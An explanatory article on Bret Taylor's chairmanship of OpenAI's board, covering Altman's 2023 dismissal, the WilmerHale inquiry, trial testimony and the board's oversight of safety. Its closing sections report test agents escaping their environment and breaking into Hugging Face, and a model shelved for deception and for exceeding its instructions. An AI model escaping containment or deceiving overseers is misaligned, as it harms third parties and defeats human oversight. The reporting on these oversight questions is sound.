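# Bret Taylor's chairmanship of the OpenAI board

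## How Taylor became chair, and how he and his critics see the job

Bret Taylor, an American software executive, has chaired the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, since November 2023. He became chair at the end of a five-day crisis in which OpenAI's directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him under pressure from staff and investors. All but one of those directors gave up their seats. Supporters credit Taylor's board with restoring order and keeping a nonprofit in control of the company. Critics say the board cleared Altman without giving a full public account and oversaw the growth of a business it cannot reliably restrain.

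### Nonprofit control and the crisis of November 2023

Altman, Elon Musk and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. Donations soon fell far short of the cost of computing. Altman later testified that he and his co-founder Greg Brockman raised about $50 million from charitable investors after Musk stopped giving, but that the work needed hundreds of millions and then billions (Local News Matters, 2026). So in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and Microsoft eventually put in $13 billion.

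According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit has governed and controlled the for-profit business from the start. In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who run it for the shareholders' benefit. The OpenAI nonprofit had no shareholders, and its directors owed their duty to the mission, so they could remove the chief executive or hold back a product even if investors lost money. Microsoft had invested billions but had no board seat or vote.

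On Friday 17 November 2023 the directors used that power. Besides Altman and Brockman, who chaired it, the board had four members: the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; the AI safety researcher Helen Toner; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. These four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They explained publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*), but gave no examples.

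The details came out in the spring of 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman, Brockman and OpenAI of betraying the charity. Toner testified that no single cause led to Altman's dismissal, and described "a pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman testified that the dismissal resulted from miscommunication and a breakdown in trust.

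The dismissal lasted less than a week. Fortune (2023) reported that by Sunday 19 November the directors had agreed in principle to step down but had not yet done so. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was leading the talks between the factions, and several people close to the talks already expected Taylor to join the new board. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman for about a day and was ready to hire hundreds of OpenAI's staff, according to Tech.co's *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*. If the board had refused to give way, OpenAI might have been left with few employees. The board reinstated Altman late on Tuesday.

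Altman testified that he would return only if the old board was replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me", Local News Matters reported. The extent of his involvement in choosing the new board was disputed at the trial. WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* gives the fullest account. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the jury texts from the weekend after the dismissal in which Altman, Nadella and Taylor discussed a board that would suit all three of them, with Taylor among the candidates. Altman replied that he had needed such reassurance to come back, and that the board that fired him had appointed the new directors and rehired him.

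Both accounts can be true. The outgoing directors cast the votes, but they had to pick people Altman would accept, because he could otherwise leave and take much of the staff with him. Taylor therefore became chair partly because Altman, the executive he would oversee, agreed to him.

Microsoft's influence on the choice looks weaker. Nadella acknowledged in court that he and colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Microsoft's chief technology officer gave a "strong, strong no" to one candidate, the former Google Cloud chief Diane Greene, in a thread described in GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*. But only one of the 14 joined OpenAI's board, and she came later, according to Lopatto's (2026) live trial coverage in The Verge. Taylor was not on the list, though Nadella took part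 in the texts about him.

The first new board consisted of Taylor as chair, Larry Summers and D'Angelo, as Altman and Taylor told staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*. Summers had been US Treasury secretary and president of Harvard. D'Angelo was the only member kept from the old board and had been one of the four who dismissed Altman. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* credits him with a major part in the talks that brought Altman back. Altman returned as chief executive but did not regain his board seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer at board meetings.

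Nadella called the changes "a first essential step" toward "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance" in a post quoted by Fortune (2023). His company had $13 billion at stake, so his endorsement is weak evidence by itself. Sutskever's testimony gives more support to the argument that OpenAI needed seasoned directors in November 2023, because he helped remove Altman and stood by his part in it. He told the court that his fellow directors had rushed, had lacked experience and had taken legal advice that "wasn't very good".

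### What Taylor brought to the post

Taylor helped create Google Maps and was co-chief executive of Salesforce, a business software company, from November 2021 to January 2023. He also chaired Twitter's board in 2022, when Musk agreed to buy the company for $44 billion and then tried to withdraw. The board sued Musk in Delaware to make him complete the purchase, and he did so that October at the agreed price. Taylor ran the board's side of the negotiations (Robison, 2024, *OpenAI Chair Bret Taylor says he’ll recuse himself*).

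The Twitter episode is the best evidence from before 2023 of how Taylor behaves as a chair under pressure. He held Musk, a very rich and very public opponent, to a contract and won. The episode became relevant again in February 2025, when Musk led a bid for OpenAI and Taylor had to face him a second time, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *Bret Taylor faced off against Elon Musk in the Twitter takeover drama*. But it is a limited guide to the OpenAI job. Twitter's directors served shareholders and could measure success by the price per share, and OpenAI's directors have no comparable measure for its mission. The harder task at OpenAI is also to oversee people inside the company, rather than to face an outside opponent as Taylor did at Twitter.

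Taylor is also chief executive of Sierra, a startup he co-founded in 2023. Sierra sells AI agents that handle customer service for other companies. In February 2024 he promised to recuse himself from OpenAI discussions or votes wherever the two businesses might overlap.

### What a chair can do alone

The chair has very little formal power beyond that of any other director. A board acts by majority vote, and a chair ordinarily has one vote. The chair's extra influence comes from setting the agenda, running the meetings, carrying messages between the directors and the chief executive, and speaking for the board in public. The title also gives little protection. Brockman was chair on 17 November 2023, when four fellow directors removed him from the post in the same decision that ended Altman's job.

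The major powers belong to the whole board. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's new board members are now the boss of Sam Altman* describes a rule from early in Taylor's tenure under which management decides whether to release a model and the directors may reverse that decision. In the recapitalization of October 2025, the OpenAI nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation owned about a quarter of OpenAI Group's shares when the change took effect. It controls the company through a separate right, held by no other shareholder, to appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. Taylor needs other directors' votes to exercise that right.

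Molo tried to turn this arrangement against Altman at the trial. Altman was chief executive of both the Foundation and the company, so Molo asked whether he would fire himself if he stepped out of line. "I have no present intent of doing so," Altman answered. The question was effective in court but slightly unfair, because Altman held only one of the eight seats on the Foundation board that OpenAI listed after the recapitalization. A majority of the other seven members could dismiss him, though critics question whether they ever would.

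Taylor still chairs the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The Foundation identified him as chair of both in July 2026, when two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, became directors, and again when it announced that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was joining its own board. The post may carry more weight for now than it would at an established charity. The Foundation began looking for an executive director in March 2026 and had named nobody by the middle of the year, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026), which leaves the board and a new staff to run it.

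### Taylor's account of the job

Taylor's fullest statement of his position as chair is *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026), a signed note dated 24 March 2026. He describes the mission as both helping people use AI against hard problems, above all disease, and preparing society for "new challenges that are already surfacing" as models grow more capable. He expected the Foundation to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on life sciences, jobs, community programs and what he calls AI resilience. This would be the start of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to resilience.

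Commercial growth pays for all this, and Taylor argues that it helps the mission. In May 2026 he testified that the recapitalization had allowed the Foundation to do more, because it could now sell some of its shares to fund work such as research on Alzheimer's disease. He had made a similar argument in December 2024, when OpenAI still planned to spin the for-profit subsidiary out as an independent company. "Our fiduciary duty is to the mission," he told an audience, according to Axios' *OpenAI's chairman wrestles with the company's future* (2024); he wanted a nonprofit with more independence and resources, and a business that could raise the money the mission required.

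This is a persuasive account of where a charity's money comes from. Altman told the court that he could not have got $200 billion into a nonprofit in any other way, and it is hard to name a charity that has. But a board can have plenty of money for Alzheimer's research and little power to hold back a product that the company wants to sell. Taylor came closest to addressing that power when he said the directors had turned down Musk's bid because they did not think it appropriate for one person to control the mission. On that view, the board exists to keep any one person from controlling AGI, and the critics would add that this person might be Altman.

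Taylor does not share the worry. He told the court that Altman had "been forthright with me and the other board members" and had grown OpenAI beyond his expectations. The prior board had dismissed Altman on the ground that he was not candid with it, but Taylor, who had worked with him for two and a half years, described the opposite experience. He was the first witness OpenAI called in its defense.

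As chair, Taylor has used mild language about whether advanced AI could do catastrophic harm. In the March 2026 note he lists biosecurity among the Foundation's first concerns and mentions "AI enabled outbreaks", which most people would consider a catastrophic risk, but he doesn't say how likely or severe they might be. The Foundation used stronger words in its announcement about Christiano, praising him for taking seriously the possibility of "catastrophic risks" and for believing that developers must prepare before their systems become more dangerous. In the same announcement, Taylor himself commended work on "the hardest questions posed by increasingly capable systems" and said that Christiano would strengthen the board's oversight.

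Taylor says even less about regulation in the note. Under the heading of model safety, he proposes to support independent testing, stronger industry standards and basic research, none of which needs a new law. He does not discuss licenses or legal limits on developers. He also does not address who should decide when a model is ready for release, so the formal rule still applies, under which management decides and the board may overrule it.

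### Jobs and the AI market

Taylor has talked more freely about the economy, mostly in interviews where he spoke as a technologist and startup founder as much as OpenAI's chair. On the business podcast Acquired in August 2025, he compared AI to an "Iron Man suit" for workers. Fortune (2025) reported that he was optimistic about productivity but expected a tough transition for the people affected. He saw the change already under way in programming, where he made his name, and thought AI might eliminate his own job.

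Taylor has a commercial interest in these views, because Sierra sells automated customer service and does better if its buyers think of AI as a suit that a worker puts on than as a replacement for the worker. To his credit, he did not pretend that the transition would be painless. Seven months later, writing as chair in the March 2026 note, he was more guarded. He did not forecast how many jobs would be lost, but wrote that AI would bring "challenges as well as opportunities" for work, and that the Foundation was consulting unions, small business owners and economists about solutions it could fund.

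Taylor's double role also shows in an October 2025 interview about whether AI investment was a bubble. He had been a Stanford student in 1999, during the dot-com boom, and he talked about how quickly success stories from such a period can go wrong. He concluded, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chairman Says a Dot-Com-Like Bust Wouldn’t Be All Bad* (2025), that such a crash would do some good. Many people in Silicon Valley share this view, since useful companies and infrastructure survived the dot-com crash.

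This view is more awkward for the chair of OpenAI than for a startup founder. Taylor testified in May 2026 that OpenAI was "decidedly not profitable" and "decidedly not cash-flow-positive today", so it depends on continued investment. The Foundation's fortune, about $130 billion at the time of the recapitalization, consists largely of OpenAI shares. A bust that helped the industry in the long run could still wipe out much of the money Taylor has promised for curing diseases and for AI resilience.

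### The critics' case

Critics of Taylor's board start with what happened to the previous one. A nonprofit board is supposed to overrule management when the mission requires it. OpenAI's board did so once, by firing Altman, and within five days most of the directors responsible had lost their seats, while Altman had his job back and a say in who would replace them. Every later director knows this, and Molo argued in effect that a board assembled to Altman's satisfaction is unlikely to use its formal power to fire him. Molo represented Musk, who is hardly a neutral critic. Musk owns a rival AI company and wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and return OpenAI to nonprofit status, as Hairsine (2026) reported in *OpenAI boss Sam Altman says Musk wanted control of company*. McCauley's criticism is harder to dismiss. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that while she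 was a director she increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful oversight of the for-profit arm, just when the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". She was describing the earlier board, which did at least try to remove the chief executive.

Since then the business has grown to a value of more than $850 billion, and the critics say the pressure on anyone who might want to slow it down has grown too. Gioino's *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026) reported that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, credits the attorneys general of California and Delaware with the main safeguards. In its *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), the campaign counts 20 concessions that the two offices secured from the company. It considers the most important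 to be a duty on OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. If outside officials had to extract that promise, the critics can fairly ask what Taylor's board would have settled for without them. Musk's lawsuit did not answer that question. In May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said that he would appeal.

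Taylor's defenders can reply that a board may be effective without dismissing anyone, and that directors have no reason to dismiss a chief executive who keeps them informed. Which side is right depends on whether the law firm WilmerHale's inquiry into Altman's dismissal, carried out for the new board, was adequate, whether the board can check management on safety and conflicts of interest, and whether the nonprofit kept real control of OpenAI when the company changed its structure.

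## The inquiry into Altman's dismissal

OpenAI reinstated Altman before investigating his dismissal. Taylor and Summers interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers at WilmerHale, Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Picks WilmerHale Lawyers for Altman Firing Investigation* (2023). The firm started on 8 December 2023, more than two weeks after Altman's return. A damning result would have forced the directors to reopen a crisis that had nearly led most of the staff to leave.

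Taylor and Summers also led the Special Committee, which commissioned the WilmerHale review and received its results. They were a sensible choice in that neither had sat on the prior board, so neither had to judge his own part in the dismissal. D'Angelo, the third director, had voted for it. But Altman had agreed to Taylor's appointment before returning. Someone without that history would have been better placed to lead the inquiry, though no one on the three-member board fit that description.

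### What WilmerHale did

The inquiry's remit covered the removal of Altman and Brockman from the board on 17 November and Altman's dismissal as chief executive. The lawyers also looked at earlier complaints about management and governance that had reached the prior board, and at other issues they came across. They interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board, its advisers and OpenAI executives, and read more than 30,000 documents. They briefed the Special Committee several times on their progress and conclusions.

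All of this comes from the announcement and summary that OpenAI published on 8 March 2024, three months after the work began. As described there, the inquiry was serious. But the Special Committee, not the law firm, released the summary, which is only a few hundred words long and does not describe any specific thing Altman did or failed to do.

### The published findings

WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust between the prior board and Altman led to his dismissal. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, pointed out the same day that the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. The finding is compatible with either a chief executive who misled his directors or directors who were unreasonable.

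The lawyers also concluded that the prior board's public statement of 17 November, which accused Altman of a lack of candor, accurately described the board's decision and the reasons for it. This finding is more favorable to the prior board than most coverage suggested, because it means the directors had no hidden motive. It does not establish that they were right about Altman.

WilmerHale found that worries about the safety or security of OpenAI's products had not prompted the dismissal. Nor had the speed of its work, the state of its finances or anything it had told investors, customers and business partners. This ended much of the speculation that the directors had discovered a dangerous model or a financial fraud. But the finding was about the directors' motives, and WilmerHale published no conclusion about whether OpenAI's products were safe or whether Altman had told the board the truth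 about safety.

The review's harshest findings concerned how the directors acted. They worked to a shortened timetable, gave key stakeholders no warning, held no full inquiry and gave Altman no chance to respond. They expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and did not foresee that it would destabilize OpenAI. This does not fit easily with the prior board's statement of 17 November, quoted by Fan and Nguyen in a law journal, which claimed that the board had conducted "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale endorsed the statement's account of the decision and the reasons for it, but not necessarily its account of the process.

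### "Did not mandate removal"

WilmerHale's best-known finding was that the prior board had acted within its "broad discretion" when it dismissed Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors were therefore free to either fire him or keep him.

The summary found that Altman's conduct did not require the board to remove him. Gerut, and probably many other readers, took this to mean that the board should not have fired him, which is a stronger claim. Very little conduct strictly obliges a board to remove a chief executive, so Altman could have behaved badly and still received this finding. The Special Committee also did not publish the standard the lawyers applied.

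A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (2024), a blog post about the affair, drew a conclusion more favorable to Altman. The commenter guessed that lying to a board would surely mandate removal, so WilmerHale presumably found no evidence of lies. This guess is reasonable, but it assumes that WilmerHale treated lying as requiring removal, which nobody has shown. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified about nonprofit boards at the 2026 trial as a paid expert for Musk. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that he called it unacceptable for a chief executive to withhold complete and reliable information from a board. Yet even Schizer described firing a chief executive who fails the mission as appropriate, and did not call it compulsory.

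After hearing WilmerHale's findings, the Special Committee recommended that the board endorse the rehiring of Altman and Brockman. In a separate decision, the board then expressed "full confidence" in both men, and Taylor announced that the directors had "unanimously concluded" that they were the right leaders. Altman's return to the board was part of the same announcement.

The lawyers had examined past events, but the directors had to decide who should run OpenAI from then on. They could properly consider the staff's loyalty and the danger of a second crisis, and could have voted the same way even if the lawyers had confirmed several of the complaints. D'Angelo's position is the strongest point in the vote's favor. He had heard the complaints firsthand and voted to dismiss Altman, but if the vote was unanimous, he now wanted Altman to stay.

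### Toner and McCauley's charges, and the reply

In May 2024 Toner and McCauley argued in The Economist that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves. Jobs & Hire's *Ex-OpenAI Board Members Casting Doubt on Altman’s Leadership* (2024) reports that they doubted self-governance could withstand the profit motive and called for outside oversight. Their main example was OpenAI. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Illusion of Self-Governance in AI and the Need for Regulation*, they wrote that some of the company's senior leaders had described Altman's leadership as toxic and abusive.

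Toner was more specific in an interview on the podcast The TED AI Show. According to Mowshowitz, she alleged that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had hidden his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund from them, and that he had lied to directors to try to push her off the board. She said that anyone could explain away a single incident, but not a consistent pattern.

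Taylor and Summers replied in The Economist that they did not accept the two former directors' claims about events at OpenAI. In response to the charge about ChatGPT, they wrote that OpenAI had released it as a research project and that the underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for more than eight months. This helps explain why nobody thought the launch important enough to mention, and Mowshowitz, a critic of Altman, agreed that the lapse was not egregious by itself. But their answer does not contradict Toner's complaint that nobody had told the board.

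Taylor and Summers judged Altman's honesty from their own experience, writing that in six months of almost daily contact they had found him "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Another commenter on Mowshowitz's post objected that the dispute was about what Altman had told the old board, and that he would naturally seem open with a new one at first. The objection is a good one, because a chief executive who has just been fired for a lack of candor and then reinstated has a strong reason to be candid with the new board.

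On the other points, the directors relied on the WilmerHale review. They stressed that Toner and McCauley had given the lawyers "ample input", and they regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that the review had "thoroughly examined". The review may have done so, but its public summary does not mention the startup fund or any attempt to remove Toner, so readers had to take the directors' word that the lawyers had looked into these matters and found nothing serious.

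Taylor and Summers also overstated the finding about safety. WilmerHale had found that safety concerns were not the prior board's reason for dismissing Altman. The two directors presented this as a rejection of the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing him, which is a judgment about whether he deserved to be dismissed.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies, questioned whether Taylor and Summers had written their essay in good faith, though he conceded in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that parts of it were true. It seems more likely that Taylor and Summers believed the lawyers had settled the matter and wanted OpenAI to get on with its work. Toner and McCauley's case had a weakness too. They had published no documents that proved an outright lie, and whatever they said in private during the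 crisis had failed to win over the people whose support they needed.

### The missing written report

In 2024 Mowshowitz wrote, "Let's see the report, then." In April 2026 the journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in The New Yorker. According to Tech Brew, they found that the inquiry into the allegations against him had never produced a written report. The Special Committee apparently received the conclusions orally, in the briefings that OpenAI had mentioned in its 2024 announcement.

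Taylor and Summers had already defended the inquiry by saying that a prestigious firm had conducted it, interviewed dozens of people and heard both of their critics. All of that is consistent with there being no written report, since lawyers can investigate carefully and then present their conclusions in a meeting. Companies that expect lawsuits often prefer this because an opponent in court may try to obtain anything written down, and Musk sued OpenAI in 2024.

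For most companies, receiving the findings in briefings rather than a written report would be an unremarkable precaution. It is harder to defend at a nonprofit whose directors owe their duty to a public mission and used the review to tell a former colleague to move on. Without a written report, nobody outside the briefings can check the summary against what the lawyers found. Directors who joined later are in much the same position, unless someone has briefed them separately.

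Farrow and Marantz did not find conclusive proof against Altman either. In WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, Marantz said that the memos behind the dismissal contained no "smoking gun", only many small incidents that added up. Farrow said that people accused Altman of deceiving board members and executives about the safety tests a product needed. But he thought the prior board had handled the dismissal badly, and after more than a hundred interviews he did not regard Altman as a villain. He thought Altman's habit of telling people what they wanted to hear very likely came from a dislike of conflict.

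WilmerHale agreed that trust had collapsed but found no conduct that required removal, perhaps because it considered each incident separately. Lawyers who do that tend to find an innocent explanation for most incidents, whereas the directors said they had acted on the pattern. The Special Committee has never disclosed whether WilmerHale considered the incidents separately or as a pattern.

### The sworn testimony of May 2026

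The trial of Musk's lawsuit supplied some of the detail missing from the summary, and most of it supports the finding that trust had broken down. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behavior. She said other people at the company had begun to copy his dishonesty. Toner said the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Sutskever then wrote his memo at other directors' request, and the board relied partly on it when it voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman, Piedmont Exedra reported.

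Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, may be the most useful witness because she did not want Altman to go. In testimony reported in Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), she described him as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and said he had at times deceived her and others. Yet she had pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted him to remain chief executive, because she feared that the company would fall apart. Her account calls for some caution because she now runs a rival AI startup, but it doesn't favour either Altman or the board.

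Apart from Altman's, the testimony also supports WilmerHale's finding that the prior board had stated its real reasons. Altman told the court "I do have doubts that was the full reason", according to the Daily Journal, and pointed out that the directors had asked him to come back the next morning. His supporters cite the inquiry in his defense, but he disagrees with it on this point. He also rejected his former colleagues' descriptions of him as dishonest.

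The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reported that Toner repeated under oath that the board had learned of the launch from social media. Shivon Zilis, another former director, recalled that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Their accounts weaken Taylor and Summers's suggestion that the launch was a minor matter, though Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

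The finding about safety needs the most qualification. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence". Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. WilmerHale's finding holds if read narrowly, because no witness described a dangerous product that prompted the dismissal. But directors who cannot rely on what a chief executive tells them cannot rely on his account of safety either, which makes Taylor and Summers's broader version of the finding much harder to accept.

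The witnesses largely agreed with WilmerHale that the dismissal was hasty. Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told the jury the firing blindsided him and the directors had given little reason for it beyond a lack of candor. Sutskever, though, had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Taylor vouched for Altman's openness in court. He also said Altman had "done a great job as CEO", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Taylor's two and a half years as chair are much better evidence than the six months he could cite in 2024, because he would have had many chances to notice if Altman had gone on misleading the board. But Taylor was not a director before the dismissal, so he could not contradict the people who were.

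None of this testimony overturns the finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Murati believed that he had deceived people and still wanted him to stay, and WilmerHale may have reached a similar view. The jury based its verdict on timing, so it didn't resolve the matter.

### What disclosure would settle

The factual dispute is about the launch of ChatGPT, the startup fund, the alleged attempt to remove Toner and the supposed legal clearance to skip a safety review. OpenAI could ask WilmerHale to write down what it found about each incident, whether it also considered them together, and what it meant by conduct that would "mandate" removal. The lawyers' notes and any records of the briefings would help outsiders check the answers. Some of this material is probably covered by attorney-client privilege, but the client can generally waive it.

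Such a disclosure could establish whether Altman had misled the prior board and, if so, whether Taylor and Summers knew that when they declared their full confidence in him. It would not prove that the prior board was right or wrong to fire him, since reasonable directors could keep a talented chief executive who had sometimes misled them.

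## Whether the board can check management on safety and conflicts of interest

When OpenAI published the WilmerHale findings in March 2024, it also announced that the board had adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened the conflict-of-interest policy and added committees, including one on mission and strategy. The board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors.

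The hotline addressed a weakness. The prior board began to consider dismissing Altman after Sutskever confided in Toner, and directors shouldn't have to depend on one executive's willingness to speak. The conflict policy is harder to judge because OpenAI has not disclosed its details, as Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026.

### Who has joined and left

Most of the current directors appear in Inside Philanthropy's *12 People to Know at the OpenAI Foundation* (2026). The last column of the table shows which board seats each person has held since October 2025, when the recapitalization created a second board.

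| Date | Change | Relevant experience | Voting seats since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before March 2024 | Bret Taylor and Adam D'Angelo already in office | Software executives | Both boards |
| March 2024 | Sam Altman returns | OpenAI's chief executive | Both boards |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann joins | Oncologist, former head of the Gates Foundation | Both boards |
| March 2024 | Nicole Seligman joins | Lawyer, former general counsel of Sony | Both boards |
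| March 2024 | Fidji Simo joins | Then chief executive of Instacart | None: she left in 2025 and became an OpenAI executive |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Former head of the National Security Agency | Both boards |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University | Foundation only |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Infrastructure investor | Both boards |
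| November 2025 | Larry Summers resigns | Former US Treasury secretary | Both boards until he resigned |
| July 2026 | David Vélez joins | Founder and head of the digital bank Nubank | Both boards |
| July 2026 | Robin Vince joins | Head of the bank BNY | Both boards |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | AI alignment researcher and US government adviser | Foundation only |

Summers resigned after the release of his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. His resignation was unrelated to OpenAI, but it left Taylor as the only one of the Special Committee's two leaders still on the board.

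Most of the new directors have run or advised large institutions, and only Kolter and Christiano are AI safety researchers. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) interprets the choice of Vélez and Vince as preparation for selling shares to the public.

Christiano is a more surprising choice, and a board that wanted only agreeable colleagues would probably not have picked him. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, and he is much more pessimistic about AI than Taylor has been in public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level, and that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining.

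### How the Safety and Security Committee works

OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after Sutskever and another senior safety researcher, Jan Leike, had left. Leike accused the company of neglecting safety in favor of "shiny products". The committee's first job was to make recommendations, and the directors on it were Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo and Seligman. Altman was therefore helping to review his own management, and Fortune (2024) remarked that his role could attract scrutiny.

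In September 2024 OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an oversight committee of the board. Taylor and Altman left the committee, Kolter became chair, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman served with him. The committee also gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

A major release now goes through roughly these steps:

1. OpenAI's staff test the model for dangerous capabilities, and an internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough.
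2. Management decides whether it wants to release the model.
3. Company leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations.
4. The committee can let the release proceed, ask for more information, require further safeguards or stop the release.

In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made the last of these powers harder to revoke. Until then, the committee's authority came from OpenAI's own board, which could have taken it back. As conditions for accepting the recapitalization, the attorneys general required that the committee remain part of the nonprofit, have a contractual right to approve OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security, and be able to halt a release. The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group but may observe its board's meetings.

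The best evidence that the committee uses its authority is Kolter's testimony in May 2026. Not For Private Gain quotes him telling the court that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice. He also said that its requests for more data before a final review had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. This sworn testimony contradicts the claim that the committee approves everything put in front of it. But Kolter didn't say which models he meant or how long the delays lasted. And because management complied with the requests, his testimony doesn't show what would happen if management refused.

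### What the committee gets to know

Kolter and his colleagues are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that they have their own staff to check what the company tells them. When a lawyer asked Taylor at the trial whether the nonprofit employed people for AI safety research, he indicated that it did not. He described OpenAI Group as the part "that does AI research and ensures safety" and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". It is reasonable for OpenAI Group to do the research, since it has the models, but the nonprofit has a duty to oversee that work, which Taylor's description omitted.

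An incident in the summer of 2026 showed why the board's ability to check management on safety matters. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realize that its own models were responsible. Its staff had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it.

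Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard any of this at the time. Its remit covers developing models as well as releasing them, but the agents were still in testing, and a committee that works mostly just before launches could easily miss trouble at that stage. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee the investigation.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on that investigation. The three then wrote to the committee and two other internal bodies. Tomek Korbak, who had been the contact for the outside auditor METR, said OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the abrupt dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

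OpenAI disputes this account. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct in the handling of information, and that it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has not given the specific reasons, so it's impossible to say who is right. Even if it had good grounds, employees who don't know why their colleagues were fired are likely to be more careful about what they report. The anonymous hotline only partly helps, because much of what a committee needs to hear is ordinary technical concerns that nobody would think of as whistleblowing.

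### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

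No source shows that the Safety and Security Committee took part in the decision to stop the model. It may have done so privately, since the public learned of its two earlier delays only because Kolter had to testify. But Jain presented the decision as the company's own, and it seems more likely that managers stopped the model before the committee had to.

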